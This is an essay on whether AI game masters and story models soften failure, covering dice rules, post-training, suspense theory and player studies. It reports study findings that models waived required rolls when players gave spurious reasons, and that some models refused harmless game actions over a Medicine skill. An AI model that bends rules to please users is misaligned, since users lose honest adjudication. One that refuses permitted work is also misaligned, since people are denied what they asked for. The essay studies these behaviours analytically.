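# Stakes, risk and meaningful failure in stories and games made with AI

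## Game masters, stakes and how language models are tuned

A tabletop role-playing game is a conversation with rules. Each player speaks for one character, and a game master describes the world, plays all the other characters, and decides what the players' actions lead to. The best-known example is Dungeons & Dragons, first published in 1974. Since 2019, people have also played such games with a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it, as game master. Many now write ordinary fiction with the same models. Some of these users complain that nothing can go wrong in the stories and games the models produce. One scene can introduce most of the terms needed to judge that complaint.

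A thief is crossing the roof of a merchant's house at night to get a ledger that would clear her brother of murder. Two guards are pacing the parapet. Her player says she will run along the ridge while both guards face the street. The game master asks for a roll, and the player rolls a 6 on a twenty-sided die. The thief falls, and the game master has to decide the consequences.

The game master decides most of a check before the player rolls the die. Under the older Dungeons & Dragons rules in 5thSRD's *Ability Checks*, the game master calls for a check when an action has a chance of failure, chooses which of the character's abilities applies, and sets a difficulty, typically from 5 (very easy) to 30 (nearly impossible). The player adds the character's bonuses to the roll and succeeds if the total reaches the difficulty. Under the current rules, available on the online play service Roll20,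 the game master still sets the difficulty and announces the result. Suppose a thief with a bonus of 5 tries to cross a roof, and the game master sets a medium difficulty of 15. She needs at least a 10 on a twenty-sided die, so she has an 11 in 20 chance of crossing. If she rolls a 6, her total is 11 and she falls.

Before any of that, the game master had to decide that the crossing needed a roll. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which the rulebook for Call of Cthulhu, a horror game about investigators, requires one: the outcome is uncertain, failure would have a meaningful consequence, and the action is not routine in the circumstances. Under these conditions, running along the merchant's roof past two guards needs a roll, but walking down his stairs in daylight does not.

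The consequences of failure differ greatly from game to game. The design studio Transneptune Games (2011) compared three examples. In Dread, failure means death or inescapable doom. In Dogs in the Vineyard, every conflict changes the characters involved. In Dungeons & Dragons, failure may mean "nothing" beyond not getting the change the player wanted.

That last case shows why four ideas need separate names. Stakes are what a character or player stands to lose or gain from an outcome, such as the ledger, the brother's life and perhaps a character the player has been fond of for a year. Genuine risk is a real chance of a bad outcome that the game master will not cancel. A game master can announce that the brother will hang if the thief falls, after privately deciding that the thief will reach the ledger whatever the roll. The stakes then sound high, but there is no risk. A consequence is any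 change in the game caused by an outcome, including a success.

A failure is meaningful when it follows from the player's choices or luck and changes what happens next. For example, a player's thief might fail a roll and fall from a roof. If she lands on a balcony, climbs back up and rolls again until she succeeds, the failure has no consequence. If guards who never saw her arrest her at breakfast, the consequence is unrelated to the fall. If she lands in the courtyard with a broken wrist and the dogs start barking, the failure is meaningful because the player's gamble has led to a new problem.

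Game masters can make failure matter without being cruel. Dungeon World, another fantasy game, attaches a choice to a middling roll. HCI Games' *Dungeon World's Dice System Is The Core Of Good Game Design* gives the example of a player who casts a spell, rolls a 9 and must choose between drawing unwelcome attention, casting less well from then on, and forgetting the spell until the character next rests. The roll still has a bad consequence, but the player regains some agency, which here means the power to make choices that change the story or game in ways the player can recognise.

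A game does not have to enforce every injury in full. Fari RPGs' *Stress & Trauma* describes a rule from Blades in the Dark, a game about criminals, that lets a player resist a consequence by spending from a limited reserve called stress. In its example, a character takes a knife in the chest, the player spends 4 stress, and the game master reduces the wound without removing it. Everyone at the table sees what the player gave up. If the game master instead silently decides that the knife missed, the player gives up nothing and may never find out that the danger was not real.

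Human game masters also protect characters from failure, and they disagree about whether they should. EN World's game design column *Worlds of Design* describes the divide between "old school" and "new school" play as a difference in attitudes to losing. Old-school game masters let characters suffer the consequences of their actions, while new-school game masters found this harder because a character's misfortune may wreck the story they had prepared. Saving the falling thief is therefore not unique to models, and any claim that models are too lenient needs a comparison with human game masters.

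### Conflict without risk, and five forms of softening

A story can be full of conflict while the player risks nothing. For example, a thief might watch from her roof as two armies burn the city, in a game where none of her choices can go badly. A story can also have little open conflict while the player risks a lot. In a quiet game about a village bakery, one careless remark might end a friendship for good, and the player may dread that more than fighting a dragon. Counting violent or hostile passages would be a misleading way to measure the player's risk, because the burning city would score far higher than the bakery.

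Softening is therefore an umbrella word for five measurable tendencies, each of which can appear without the others:

- Less conflict in the text: the guards on the parapet become a friendly watchman who wishes the thief good evening.
- Early resolution of tension: a guard shouts "Who's there?", and in the next sentence he decides it was a cat.
- Happier endings: the thief loses the ledger halfway through, but the last page pardons her brother anyway.
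- Weaker villains: the merchant who framed the brother apologises as soon as someone confronts him.
- Cancelled player failures: the die says she falls, and a hay cart catches her, unhurt, with the ledger in her hand.

Tension here means a reader's or player's sustained uncertainty about an outcome they care about. "Softening" is a neutral term here, since someone who asks for a bedtime story wants most of the things on the list.

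The fifth tendency is the easiest to check, because the rules specify what should have happened, but a game master can also prevent a failure by never asking for the roll. To measure this, Chen and colleagues built 5,376 player statements, most of them about actions that require a roll, and asked 22 models released between January 2025 and June 2026 whether each action required one. Some statements were plain ("I try to climb the wall"). Others added a spurious reason why the climb could not fail, such as the rough edges of the bricks. On average the models waived 9.26% of the required rolls. GPT-5.4 waived about 8% when the player spoke plainly and 43% when the player gave a spurious reason. Three of the OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, never required a roll for a routine action, so all their mistakes favoured the player.

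This pattern is lopsided, but the routine actions were free of risk by design and probably easy to recognise, and three quarters of the statements used wording meant to mislead. Chen and colleagues suspect that models trained to please treat a player's statement as a writing prompt to go along with. Their test cannot show whether they are right, because it compared finished products, which had each been through several kinds of training.

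### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers first train a base model only to predict text, using an enormous quantity of books, websites and code. The base model continues whatever document it is given. Given "The thief slipped on the wet slates and", it continues the way stories containing such a line tend to, so the thief sometimes dies. Given a polite request to run a game, it may well produce a second polite request, since that is often what comes next on a forum. Everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into a usable assistant is called post-training.

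Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. People, or other models, write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers just as it learned to predict web pages. From these examples, the model learns to write like an assistant and picks up their stylistic preferences. If most of the sample stories end in a reconciliation, the model can learn to end stories that way before any rater has compared its answers.

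In preference tuning, the model produces two answers to the same request, and a human or AI rater picks the better one. In the older method, the developer uses many of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores an answer by estimating how much raters would like it. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. Both methods usually rely on the same mathematical model of how raters choose.

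Neither method inherently favours gentle stories. If raters consistently picked the version in which the thief breaks her wrist, the model would learn to write such injuries. But raters who compare two short replies see the thief fall or land safely without seeing how the broken wrist could become the best part of the game three hours later, so they may prefer the safe landing. This is plausible, but experiments are needed to establish whether it happens.

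Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. The model gets its reward if the sum is right or the code passes its tests. No comparable check exists for tension in a chapter, so RLVR has no obvious direct effect on most fiction. It would suit parts of the game master's job better, since a program can check whether the die showed a failure and whether the character's health went down.

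Safety training differs from preference tuning, although developers use many of the same techniques for both and often do them together. Preference tuning moves a model towards answers that raters like better, while safety training moves it away from answers that could do harm, even if the person asking would have liked them. The two also cause different problems. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the Claude models refused to answer 43 times, mostly over the game's Medicine skill, and no other company's models refused. This looks like safety training wrongly triggered by a harmless game. The survey *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case in CALYPSO, a set of tools for human game masters, where the underlying model's conditioning against racial bias sometimes stopped it from describing the races of fantasy creatures.

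A safety policy is unlikely to forbid a story in which a thief breaks her wrist. When a model spares her the injury, safety training is therefore a less obvious explanation, though a model could in principle overlearn caution and apply it where nobody wanted it.

### From AI Dungeon to the present

AI Dungeon, the first widely played AI game master, predates nearly all of this tuning. Nick Walton, at Brigham Young University, had recently played Dungeons & Dragons for the first time when he tried using GPT-2, OpenAI's text predictor, as a game master at a hackathon in March 2019. The first version of AI Dungeon offered players a list of actions. The second, in December 2019, let them type anything. Walton had trained its model further on interactive stories from a hobbyist website, and more than 100,000 people played within a week.

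This was in effect a base model with extra practice in adventure stories. It used no dice, and no rater had compared its answers. Players did not find it too careful. Reviewers complained of abrupt shifts in the story and forgotten events. After the game moved to the larger GPT-3 in 2020, they also complained of graphic and sexual material that nobody had asked for. One early reviewer did find the adventures passive and vague, which suggests that preference tuning is not to blame for every weak story. In April 2021 Walton's company, Latitude, added a filter against sexual content involving children, which also flagged harmless phrases like "eight-year-old laptop". A filter of that kind sits outside the model, so it can make a game tamer without changing the model's training.

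Gallotta and colleagues recount that by the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers had added instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning that uses a reward model. Most of the models that people now ask to run games are tuned this way. Some projects gave the model the game master's whole job, while others kept a human in charge. CALYPSO suggests encounters and ideas to the game master, and Shoelace helps the game master look things up and plan.

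*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the second sort. One model writes a plot, describes three rooms and narrates. A second model, the judge, accepts or rejects whatever the player types. In combat, a twenty-sided die decides whether an action works, and any character can die. Yet six of the nine experienced players who tried it answered "no" or "rather no" when asked whether their choices had an impact. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute this to the narrating model receiving only a short stretch of recent play, and to a conflict between keeping the plot coherent and letting players change it. They ran the system on small models, well behind the best of 2026. The result is still a useful warning that players whose choices change nothing may blame the model's niceness when the actual cause is its limited memory.

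Commercial developers have gone further with the rules engine, ordinary program code that rolls dice, tracks health and possessions, and fixes outcomes that the language model must then narrate. Latitude opened a new game of this type, Voyage, to the public in August 2026. The announcement that April, *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*, contrasts the game's "impartial Game Master" with the "agreeable improvisation" that most AI systems default to. Latitude was promoting its own product, so its claim about other AI systems proves little, but the company evidently expected players to recognise the problem.

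A player who finds today's games gentler than the AI Dungeon of 2019 may be right without knowing why, because much has changed since then. Models are larger and have longer memories, and developers have added example answers, preference tuning, safety training, filters and rules engines, often several at once. Researchers first need to establish whether current models soften stories and games more than human writers and game masters do, and in which of the five ways. If they do, researchers can test whether preference tuning is the cause by comparing the same model before and after that stage, with as little else changed as possible.

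## Theories of why the chance of failure matters

A game master who saves a player's thief from breaking her wrist in a fall takes something from the player only if the chance of injury was worth having. Philosophers, game designers, psychologists and economists have argued that people want a chance of failure in their games and stories, even though they hope not to fail. They disagree about what purpose that chance serves, and so about what a rescue would spoil.

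### Obstacles that players choose

The French sociologist Roger Caillois, in *Man, Play and Games*, defined play as a free activity, separate from the rest of life, whose outcome nobody can foresee. *Mastering uncertainty* (Deterding, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) quotes his insistence that "doubt must remain until the end". By this standard, a scene in which a thief crosses a roof is not play if the thief cannot fall, even if the game master describes the slates as slippery.

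In *The Structure and Classification of Games* (1955), Caillois sorted games by whether competition, chance or make-believe dominates. He thought make-believe and chance hardly mixed, because a gambler waits passively while an actor actively plays someone else. Dungeons & Dragons combined them in 1974. Its players speak as their characters, then wait for the result of a die roll. Players who mainly want to act out a character may resent losing that character to a bad roll. If the game master overrules the roll, players who mainly enjoy the chance may resent that.

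The game designer Greg Costikyan argued in his 2013 book that games need uncertainty to hold our interest. The review *Uncertainty in Games by Greg Costikyan* lists the kinds he found, including randomness, hidden information, the unpredictable choices of other players, the difficulty of a puzzle, and anticipation of where a story is going. A game master who ignores failed rolls removes the uncertainty that comes from randomness, but the player may still wonder who framed the thief's brother. The reviewer also points out an apparent contradiction. Costikyan held that puzzles are not games, because their answers follow from what the player already knows, yet he counted the puzzle-solver's doubt as a kind of uncertainty. The solver is unsure of an answer that already exists, much as a reader can be unsure how a printed story ends.

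In 1978, the philosopher Bernard Suits tried to explain why anyone would want an obstacle in the first place. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his short definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Players accept rules that make their goal harder to reach because those rules make the activity possible. Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude. Under this definition, a poker player who cheats may get the pot, but he has swapped the goal of winning the game for the goal of getting money, since nobody can win a game without playing by its rules.

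Likewise, if the game master quietly ignores a failed roll, the player gets the ledger but, on Suits's account, has not won it. The game master cheated for her, without her choosing it. Many rulebooks let the game master overrule the dice, and under those rules nobody has cheated, but the obstacle was smaller than the player thought when she agreed to face it.

In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen builds on Suits by separating two motives for playing. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for money or honour. A striving player takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen tries hard to beat his wife at racquetball. An achievement player in his position would be foolish to turn down free lessons that only he could take, but Nguyen thinks it would make sense for him to refuse them because they would ruin an even match.

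He also describes "stupid games" such as Twister, in which the best part is the collapse at the end. It is funny only if everyone was really trying to stay up. Striving play explains how the thief's player can beg for a good roll and still feel cheated when the game master ignores a bad one. During the fall she wants the thief to live, but when she chose the game, she wanted one in which the thief could die. Asking her mid-fall which outcome she prefers would reveal only her wish for the thief to live.

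### The paradox of failure

The game scholar Jesper Juul stated the puzzle most clearly in *The Art of Failure*, whose opening appeared in Salon as *Video games make us all losers!* (2013). People generally avoid failure, and they fail when they play games, yet they seek games out and prefer those in which they fail at least some of the time. Juul describes finishing the main mode of the puzzle game Meteos on his first attempt without failing once. This made him angry, and he did not play it again for more than a year.

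Juul argues that failing at a game exposes a real inadequacy in the player, one she may not have known about, and that a good game also gives her a fair chance to repair it. The pleasure comes from escaping that inadequacy, and players risk their time and self-esteem for the chance to do so. Juul rejects two easier answers. Aristotle's idea of catharsis, in which tragedy purges the audience of pity and fear, does not fit because a humiliating defeat creates the humiliation in the first place. The idea that failure is painless because "it's just a game" is also wrong, since people do get upset.

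The gamble works only if the player accepts the blame for failing. Juul observes that players dislike being responsible for a failure, but they dislike a game even more when they don't feel responsible. When he got stuck in a desert level of the rhythm game Patapon, he found more than 150,000 search results on the problem, decided with relief that the game was at fault, and put it back in its box.

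Juul's theory fits tabletop play imperfectly, because rolling a 6 on a twenty-sided die exposes no inadequacy in the player. The thief's player can blame herself for running along the ridge instead of waiting for fog, but not for the roll. Bad luck can still produce a meaningful failure, but it leaves the player little to correct. If Juul is correct, a game master helps the player more by telling her the odds before she commits than by asking for more rolls.

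Some psychological evidence also counts against the idea that people want to fail. According to self-determination theory, which is widely used, games satisfy a need to feel competent. Deterding and colleagues point out that people with this need should prefer games they always win. They quote leading proponents of the theory, who admit there is little evidence that modest amounts of negative feedback motivate anyone. Most of the existing evidence shows that praise raises motivation and criticism lowers it. Deterding and colleagues suggest that players enjoy doing better than they expected, or more exactly, reducing their uncertainty faster than they expected. A player who expects to succeed at everything has little room to do better than expected.

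### Suspense as an expected change in belief

Readers of fiction enjoy danger without running any risk, so testing one's own abilities cannot be the whole appeal of danger. The psychologists Brewer and Lichtenstein traced much of the enjoyment of stories to the order in which the author releases information in *Stories Are to Entertain* (1982). In their example, a sniper shoots a man named Charles through his window. To create suspense, the author mentions the waiting sniper first, then has Charles walk slowly towards the window. To create surprise, the author hides the sniper until the glass breaks. To create curiosity, the author opens with Charles already dead, so that readers know they have missed something.

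Brewer and Lichtenstein predicted that readers would enjoy these arrangements most when the author also resolved them, and their own experiments confirmed this. Charles does not know he is in danger, and the reader cannot warn him. Suspense therefore requires only that the reader expect consequences for someone and not yet know what they are, even if the character is unafraid and the reader has no power over events.

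Unlike a film viewer, a player must also act. Klimmt, Vorderer and Roth, in *Text on suspense, games and IS*, argue that the pleasure of suspense comes afterwards, not from the suspense itself. The body calms down more slowly than the mind, so a player who escapes danger still has a racing heart when she realises she is safe, and she experiences the leftover excitement as intense relief. She can also feel proud of having brought about her escape, whereas a film viewer feels only the relief. A player who knows that the game master saved her probably loses most of that pride too.

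The economists Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, gave suspense a mathematical definition. A reader or player has a belief about how things will turn out, expressed as a probability. The next piece of news will move that belief. The larger the possible movements, the greater the suspense now. Surprise is the size of the movement that then occurs. Their measure of suspense rests on the variance of the next belief:

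variance = Σ P(s) × (μₛ − μ)²

Here μ is the current belief, s is a possible next event, P(s) is its probability, and μₛ is what the belief would become if s happened. The sum runs over all possible next events. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reported a blackjack experiment that supported the definition.

Suppose the thief has a 0.5 chance of crossing the roof. Before the roll, her player's belief in success is 0.5. Afterwards it is 1 or 0, a change of 0.5 either way. The average squared change is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. For any check with two outcomes, this average simplifies to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success.

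Suppose that the game master rescues 80% of failures and the player knows it. Out of 100 attempts, 50 succeed on the roll, 40 succeed by rescue and 10 fail. The chance of success is 90%, and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the game master rescues every failure, the player learns nothing from the roll, and the variance is zero.

| Failures rescued | Chance of success | Variance of next belief |
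|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.25 |
| One in five | 60% | 0.24 |
| Half | 75% | 0.19 |
| Four in five | 90% | 0.09 |
| All | 100% | 0 |

Rescuing one failure in five barely reduces the variance, but later rescues reduce it much more. The loss of suspense also depends on the version of the measure. In their baseline version, Ely and colleagues add up the variances for all the outcomes and take the square root, so going from no rescues to four in five reduces suspense by 40% instead of 64%.

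On a very hard check, rescues can add suspense. If the thief has a one-in-ten chance of success, the variance is only 0.09, because her player already expects her to fail. Rescuing her from half of her failures raises her chance of success to 55% and the variance to almost 0.25. Under this formula, leniency reduces suspense only when it makes the outcome more predictable, and certain defeat is as lacking in suspense as certain success.

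Deterding and colleagues describe an older psychological model, Atkinson's theory of achievement. In it, the drive to attempt something is the person's wish to succeed multiplied by the probability of success, p, and by the value of succeeding. Atkinson set that value at 1 − p, because easy wins bring little pride. The last two terms multiply to p(1 − p), the same expression as the variance. The match does not prove either model right, since Atkinson was modelling pride and the economists were modelling entertainment, but in both models an even chance is the most gripping.

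Ely and colleagues assume that audiences prefer a little suspense in every chapter to the same total in one chapter. In the square-root version of their model, revealing the answer to a question with even odds in four equal steps produces twice the total suspense of revealing it at once. This makes the complaint about early resolution more precise. An author who has the guard decide at once that he heard a cat resolves in one step a doubt that might have lasted the whole crossing.

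The player also has to care about the outcome. Ely and colleagues allow for some outcomes mattering more than others, and they note that people with nothing at stake feel little suspense. If nobody needs the merchant's ledger, an even chance of getting it is dull. They add that stakes can also be too high for fun, as when someone is waiting for the result of an operation.

### When the player does not know about the rescues

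The variance is calculated from what the player believes. If she thinks the thief has an even chance, she feels the suspense of an even chance, even if the game master has already decided to save the thief. Ely and colleagues apply the same model to game shows in which whether the suitcase holds the prize is settled before the contestant starts. Nobody minds this. A single secret rescue that is never discovered doesn't reduce the player's suspense, which is the best argument for secret rescues.

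Repeated rescues can make a player suspect that her game master is secretly preventing failure. Suppose she starts with a 1% suspicion that the game master rescues four failures in five, and then succeeds at ten checks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success. An honest game master would produce that run about once in a thousand times, and a rescuing one about 35% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her suspicion should rise to about 78%. She will then expect the eleventh check to succeed about 81% of the time, and the variance of its outcome will have dropped from 0.25 to 0.15, even if the game master has admitted nothing. If she rolls her own dice, she will find out sooner because she can see when a failed roll is followed by a rescue.

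Real players do not do this arithmetic, and some never notice. But writers have a similar problem even with readers who only guess. Ely and colleagues imagine a mystery novelist, Mrs. X, who has pointed strongly to the butler but is tempted to make the maid the murderer for a more surprising ending. If readers come to expect such tricks, they will stop believing her clues. To keep the clues credible, she has to make the butler guilty as often as they suggest, which means publishing some dull books. Similarly, a game master who wants every session to end well may please the player at the time with each rescue, but a reputation for rescues makes the next danger less frightening. The problem rarely arises in sport, because the opposing team wants to win.

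A game master can help a player without deceiving her by openly making the task easier. Ely and colleagues consider fans who enjoy a tense match but above all want their own team to win. The best match for them starts with odds in their team's favour. The tabletop equivalent is a roof that is easier to cross. If the player has a 70% chance of crossing, the variance of the outcome is still 0.21, compared with 0.25 at even odds, and she knows her chances.

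### Whether choices must really matter

A similar dispute concerns agency, which the scholar Janet Murray defined, in a much-quoted phrase, as the "satisfying power to take meaningful action" and see the results of one's decisions. Murray distinguished agency from being busy. A player in a board game of pure chance may spin dials and move pieces all evening without any agency, because she doesn't choose her moves and their effects are unrelated to her intentions. Chess, by contrast, gives players a lot of agency. So real risk does not guarantee agency, and a player might have a lot of agency without any roll that could go badly, for example when deciding which of two princes inherits a kingdom.

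Michael Mateas, a designer and researcher of interactive drama, located agency in the structure of the work. Murray had described it as something the player feels, which might make a good enough illusion seem sufficient. On Mateas's account, players experience agency when what the plot makes them want to do matches what they can do. The shooting game Quake gives players no reason to want to chat to the monsters, so they don't miss being unable to. Many adventure games offer dozens of possible actions but no dramatic reason to prefer one over another.

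Wardrip-Fruin, Mateas and colleagues (2009) argue in *Agency Reconsidered* that a player can feel in control without having agency. In their thought experiment, you watch a recording of someone else's game while holding a controller that does nothing. By luck, the recorded player does everything you want at the exact moment you press the button, so you feel in control. They deny that this is agency, which they say requires both a player with desires and a working model of the fictional world that responds to her actions.

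Their practical argument is that players eventually see through illusions. Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist, turned users' sentences back into questions. It could seem to understand for a few exchanges, until someone asked "Can I ask you for help" and got back a garbled question about asking "I" for help. SimCity, a game about running a city, can also defy players' expectations, since the original does not allow homes and shops in the same zone. But while experimenting with Eliza reveals only that there is no therapist, experimenting with SimCity teaches players how the simulated city works, which helps them make better decisions.

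The evidence from Façade, an interactive drama by Mateas and Andrew Stern, is more mixed. Early in the drama, the two characters press the player to take sides and respond clearly when she does. Later, she can't easily tell which of her actions have any effect. Some players went on consoling and provoking the characters even when their words changed nothing in the program. One said, "I felt that I could do a lot. I just didn't know what". Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues conclude that players expected to have more influence because they had real influence early on. The illusion of influence may therefore last for some time if players have had real influence first.

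A language model is far better than Eliza at seeming responsive. It can answer almost anything a player types with a fitting paragraph, so she may take weeks to discover that the merchant was always going to lose. Good outcomes also tend to make people feel more in control than bad ones do, so a player may rate her agency highly when the game master never lets her fail, even if she has little. Suppose she can enter a house by the roof, which is quick and works half the time, or by the cellar, which is slow and works four times in five. She has a real decision to make. If the game master rescues every failure, both ways always work, and she has no reason to take the slow one.

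### Altered dice, character death and failing forward

Game masters argued about this long before they had formulas for it. Many roll dice behind a cardboard screen, partly so that they can secretly change the result, which is known as fudging. The 2014 *Dungeon Master's Guide* for Dungeons & Dragons allowed fudging, and suggested that a game master might turn a second devastating blow into an ordinary hit or a miss. It warned against doing so often or letting the players find out because, as with Mrs. X, they might conclude that they faced no real risk.

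Game masters who fudge dice rolls usually defend it as a way to repair a problem. They may have made the guards too strong, or three unlikely rolls may be about to kill a new player's character in the first half hour. They argue that a person can tell whether a defeat is fair or the result of poor planning, which dice can't do. Opponents reply that the game master can fix the mistake openly, by admitting that the guards were too strong and weakening them. They also argue that there is no reason to roll if only one result is acceptable. Some groups roll every die in the open so that nobody has to wonder whether a result was changed, though the game master still decides the difficulty and the consequences.

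Character death is the hardest case. It makes danger credible, and players remember a death they could have avoided. But it also ends the character's choices, and the player may spend the rest of the evening watching. Players devoted to a character they have played for years may be close to the point Ely and colleagues describe, where the stakes are too high for entertainment. Some groups therefore agree that no character dies without the player's consent. Under that rule, a thief can still lose her brother, her good name or the use of her hand.

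Failing forward is the practice of making a failed roll move the story forward. If a thief fails to pick a lock and there is no other way in, the game stalls, and the group may keep rolling until someone succeeds. A game master who uses failing forward might let the thief open the door just as the merchant's wife comes downstairs. The story continues, but the thief now has a witness to deal with.

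Video game designers have reached much the same solution. Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues contrast two games from 2008, Far Cry 2 and Prince of Persia. The designers of Far Cry 2, a shooting game, expected plans to go wrong. Guns jam, and the hero has attacks of malaria. When the player is about to die, a companion may turn up and help, and the fight carries on from the new situation. Prince of Persia also saves the player but makes her try the same thing again. Both games soften failure, but the player has to make a new plan only in Far Cry 2.

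Failing forward, in which a failed roll still moves the story along, can end up cancelling the failure. If a witness spots a thief after a failed roll but turns out to be friendly and holds the door, the thief has lost nothing by failing. A player can check for this by asking whether she would have given anything up to avoid the failed roll. If success and failure lead to the same scene with the same losses, she had no reason to feel suspense, whatever the odds.

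### Play and reading with little risk

Many people do not want to risk failure, as several of the theorists above acknowledge. Juul notes that players differ in how much they are willing to gamble, and that some prefer no risk at all. Nguyen accepts that Suits's definition leaves out some kinds of play. He grants that narrative role-playing games such as Fiasco seem to involve no obstacles, and he treats make-believe as a separate form of play with its own value. Caillois used the name *paidia* for free, exuberant play, such as a child playing with a rattle, and saw it as the source of all other play.

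Cosy games, in which players might tend a garden or decorate a house, depend on pleasures of this sort. Klimmt and colleagues explain these pleasures through curiosity. When nothing presses the player to act, she can explore and experiment, and discoveries such as a new room or a new friend satisfy her without any threat. The researchers add that exploring becomes boring when she finds nothing. A cosy game can therefore do without danger, but it still needs things the player could not have predicted. Deterding and colleagues similarly argue that players enjoy idle games, which present no apparent challenge and largely play themselves, because progress regularly speeds up.

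Comfort reading is harder for the variance account to explain. Readers of romance usually know that the couple will end up together, and someone rereading a favourite novel knows the whole plot. Both enjoy the book with almost no uncertainty about the ending. A first-time reader may still wonder about smaller matters, such as how the quarrel will start, but a rereader already knows these too and may simply want the company of the characters. Ely and colleagues do not claim that information is all a novel offers, and they list elegant prose among its other attractions. In *Story Structure and Reader Affect in American and Hungarian Short Stories*, suspense and empathy together best predicted how much readers liked a story.

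In play centred on relationships, two players may spend an evening on a conversation between estranged sisters, with no dice and no plan. Some groups play mainly to express the characters and would be happy with a guaranteed reconciliation, while others want a real possibility that one sister will not forgive. A game master who makes her forgive at the first apology spoils the evening only for the second kind of group. The transcript might look the same in both cases, so nobody can judge the game master's decision without knowing what the players had asked for.

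### Agreeing limits in advance

Many tabletop groups hold a "session zero" before the first game to discuss the tone, the danger to characters and the subjects they want to avoid. The designer Ron Edwards introduced the common terms "lines" and "veils" for such limits. A line is something that will not appear in the game at all, while a veil covers something that may happen but that the group will not describe, as when a film cuts away before a sex scene.

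Both kinds of limit restrict content, but they need not change the chance of failure. Suppose one player cannot enjoy a scene in which animals suffer, and another does not want to hear torture described. The group draws a line at harm to animals, so the merchant's courtyard has a bell instead of dogs, and it puts a veil over torture. The thief can still fall, the bell can still bring the guards, and the magistrate's men can still force a name out of her. The game master skips the details, says that she talked and that her accomplice is now in a cell, and moves the story to the next morning, when the player still has to deal with the consequences.

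People cannot foresee everything that will upset them, so many groups also use John Stavropoulos's X-Card. Anyone can tap a card marked with an X, without explaining why, and the group drops or changes whatever has just come up. In principle, a player could tap it to escape a fair defeat, and the game master could not question her. Groups accept that risk because otherwise a distressed player would have to justify herself before anyone would stop. They can still keep the result of the roll and change only the upsetting detail, so that the thief is caught in some other way.

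## Experiments on how players respond to danger and loss

Players should enjoy a close contest more than an easy win if suspense is part of the fun of a game, but they should prefer the easy win if they mainly want to feel competent. Psychologists have tested both predictions with ordinary video games. Players preferred close contests in some experiments and easy games in others, and two of the most careful experiments found little difference.

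### Close contests and easy wins

Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal (2015), in *Enjoying the possibility of defeat*, compared how suspense and competence affect enjoyment. In their first experiment, 72 undergraduates played Speed Slice, a Nintendo Wii sword game in which each player tries to slice objects before the opponent does. According to Jarrett (2015), in *Why the risk of losing is more fun than an easy win*, the students thought they were playing against the console, but their opponent was a well-practised researcher hidden nearby, who could let them race ahead or keep the scores level. Now and then the game stopped and the students answered questions about how it felt.

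Players felt most competent when they were far ahead and felt the most suspense when the scores were close, but they enjoyed the game most when they were slightly ahead. Close scores raised suspense, and that suspense statistically accounted for the extra enjoyment.

In a follow-up, different students played Speed Slice and another game, Duel, twice each. The researchers arranged for each student to win one game easily both times and the other narrowly both times, then let them choose which to play in a final round. Sixty-nine percent chose the game they had won narrowly, although students had felt less competent while playing it. Those who chose the easy game tended to have worried more about performing well.

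The students in the follow-up won all their games, so their choices show that people like to come close to losing but don't show that they like to lose. The danger was partly fake, because the hidden researcher acted much like a game master who fudges dice behind a screen, yet the students still felt the suspense. This supports the argument that a secret rescue does a player no harm as long as she doesn't know about it, though these students had only one session in which to become suspicious.

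People who pick their own opponents may prefer worse than even odds. Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi studied internet chess players in *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities*. According to Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs That Entertain*, those players enjoyed themselves most against opponents rated about 250 points above them on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. Under the usual Elo formula, a player facing such an opponent can expect about 19% of the available points, far from the even odds at which suspense is greatest under the variance formula.

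Gandhi and colleagues analysed 2.8 million matches of League of Legends, in which two teams of five fight for about half an hour to destroy each other's base. They estimated each team's chance of winning at every minute, then checked whether each player started another match within an hour. Winners were more likely to play again than losers. But among players with the same result, those whose team had been likely to win for most of the match were less likely to play again. Players were more likely to continue after a comeback than after a comfortable win, and less likely to continue after losing a lead than after a defeat they had expected. For winners, an increase of one standard deviation in the average chance of victory reduced further play by as much as losing did. For losers, the reduction was one and a half times as large.

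Players tended to play more after suspenseful matches, especially if they had lost, and less after surprising ones. The finding on surprise fits poorly with the view that audiences enjoy both. However, this was not an experiment, and players who start another match after losing may be trying to make up for the defeat rather than enjoying themselves. Two of the researchers worked for Riot Games, which makes League of Legends and had an obvious interest in what keeps people playing.

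### The search for an ideal difficulty

Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, criticised the hidden-opponent method as imprecise and open to experimenter bias. They replaced the human opponent with a program. In their board game, Explorers vs Owls, two players move pieces around a grid to collect coins, and luck plays no part after the initial layout. The program chose moves that would bring the final score close to one of three targets: a 15-point win for the human player, a draw, or a 15-point defeat. Human players typically scored about 30.

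The researchers published their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. Each of the 311 online participants played a short tutorial and two full games against one version of the program, then answered seven questions about enjoyment. The researchers told participants that they had earned their payment and could leave or play again.

| Program's target | Players who won | Average enjoyment (7 to 49) | Chose to play again |
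|---|---|---|---|
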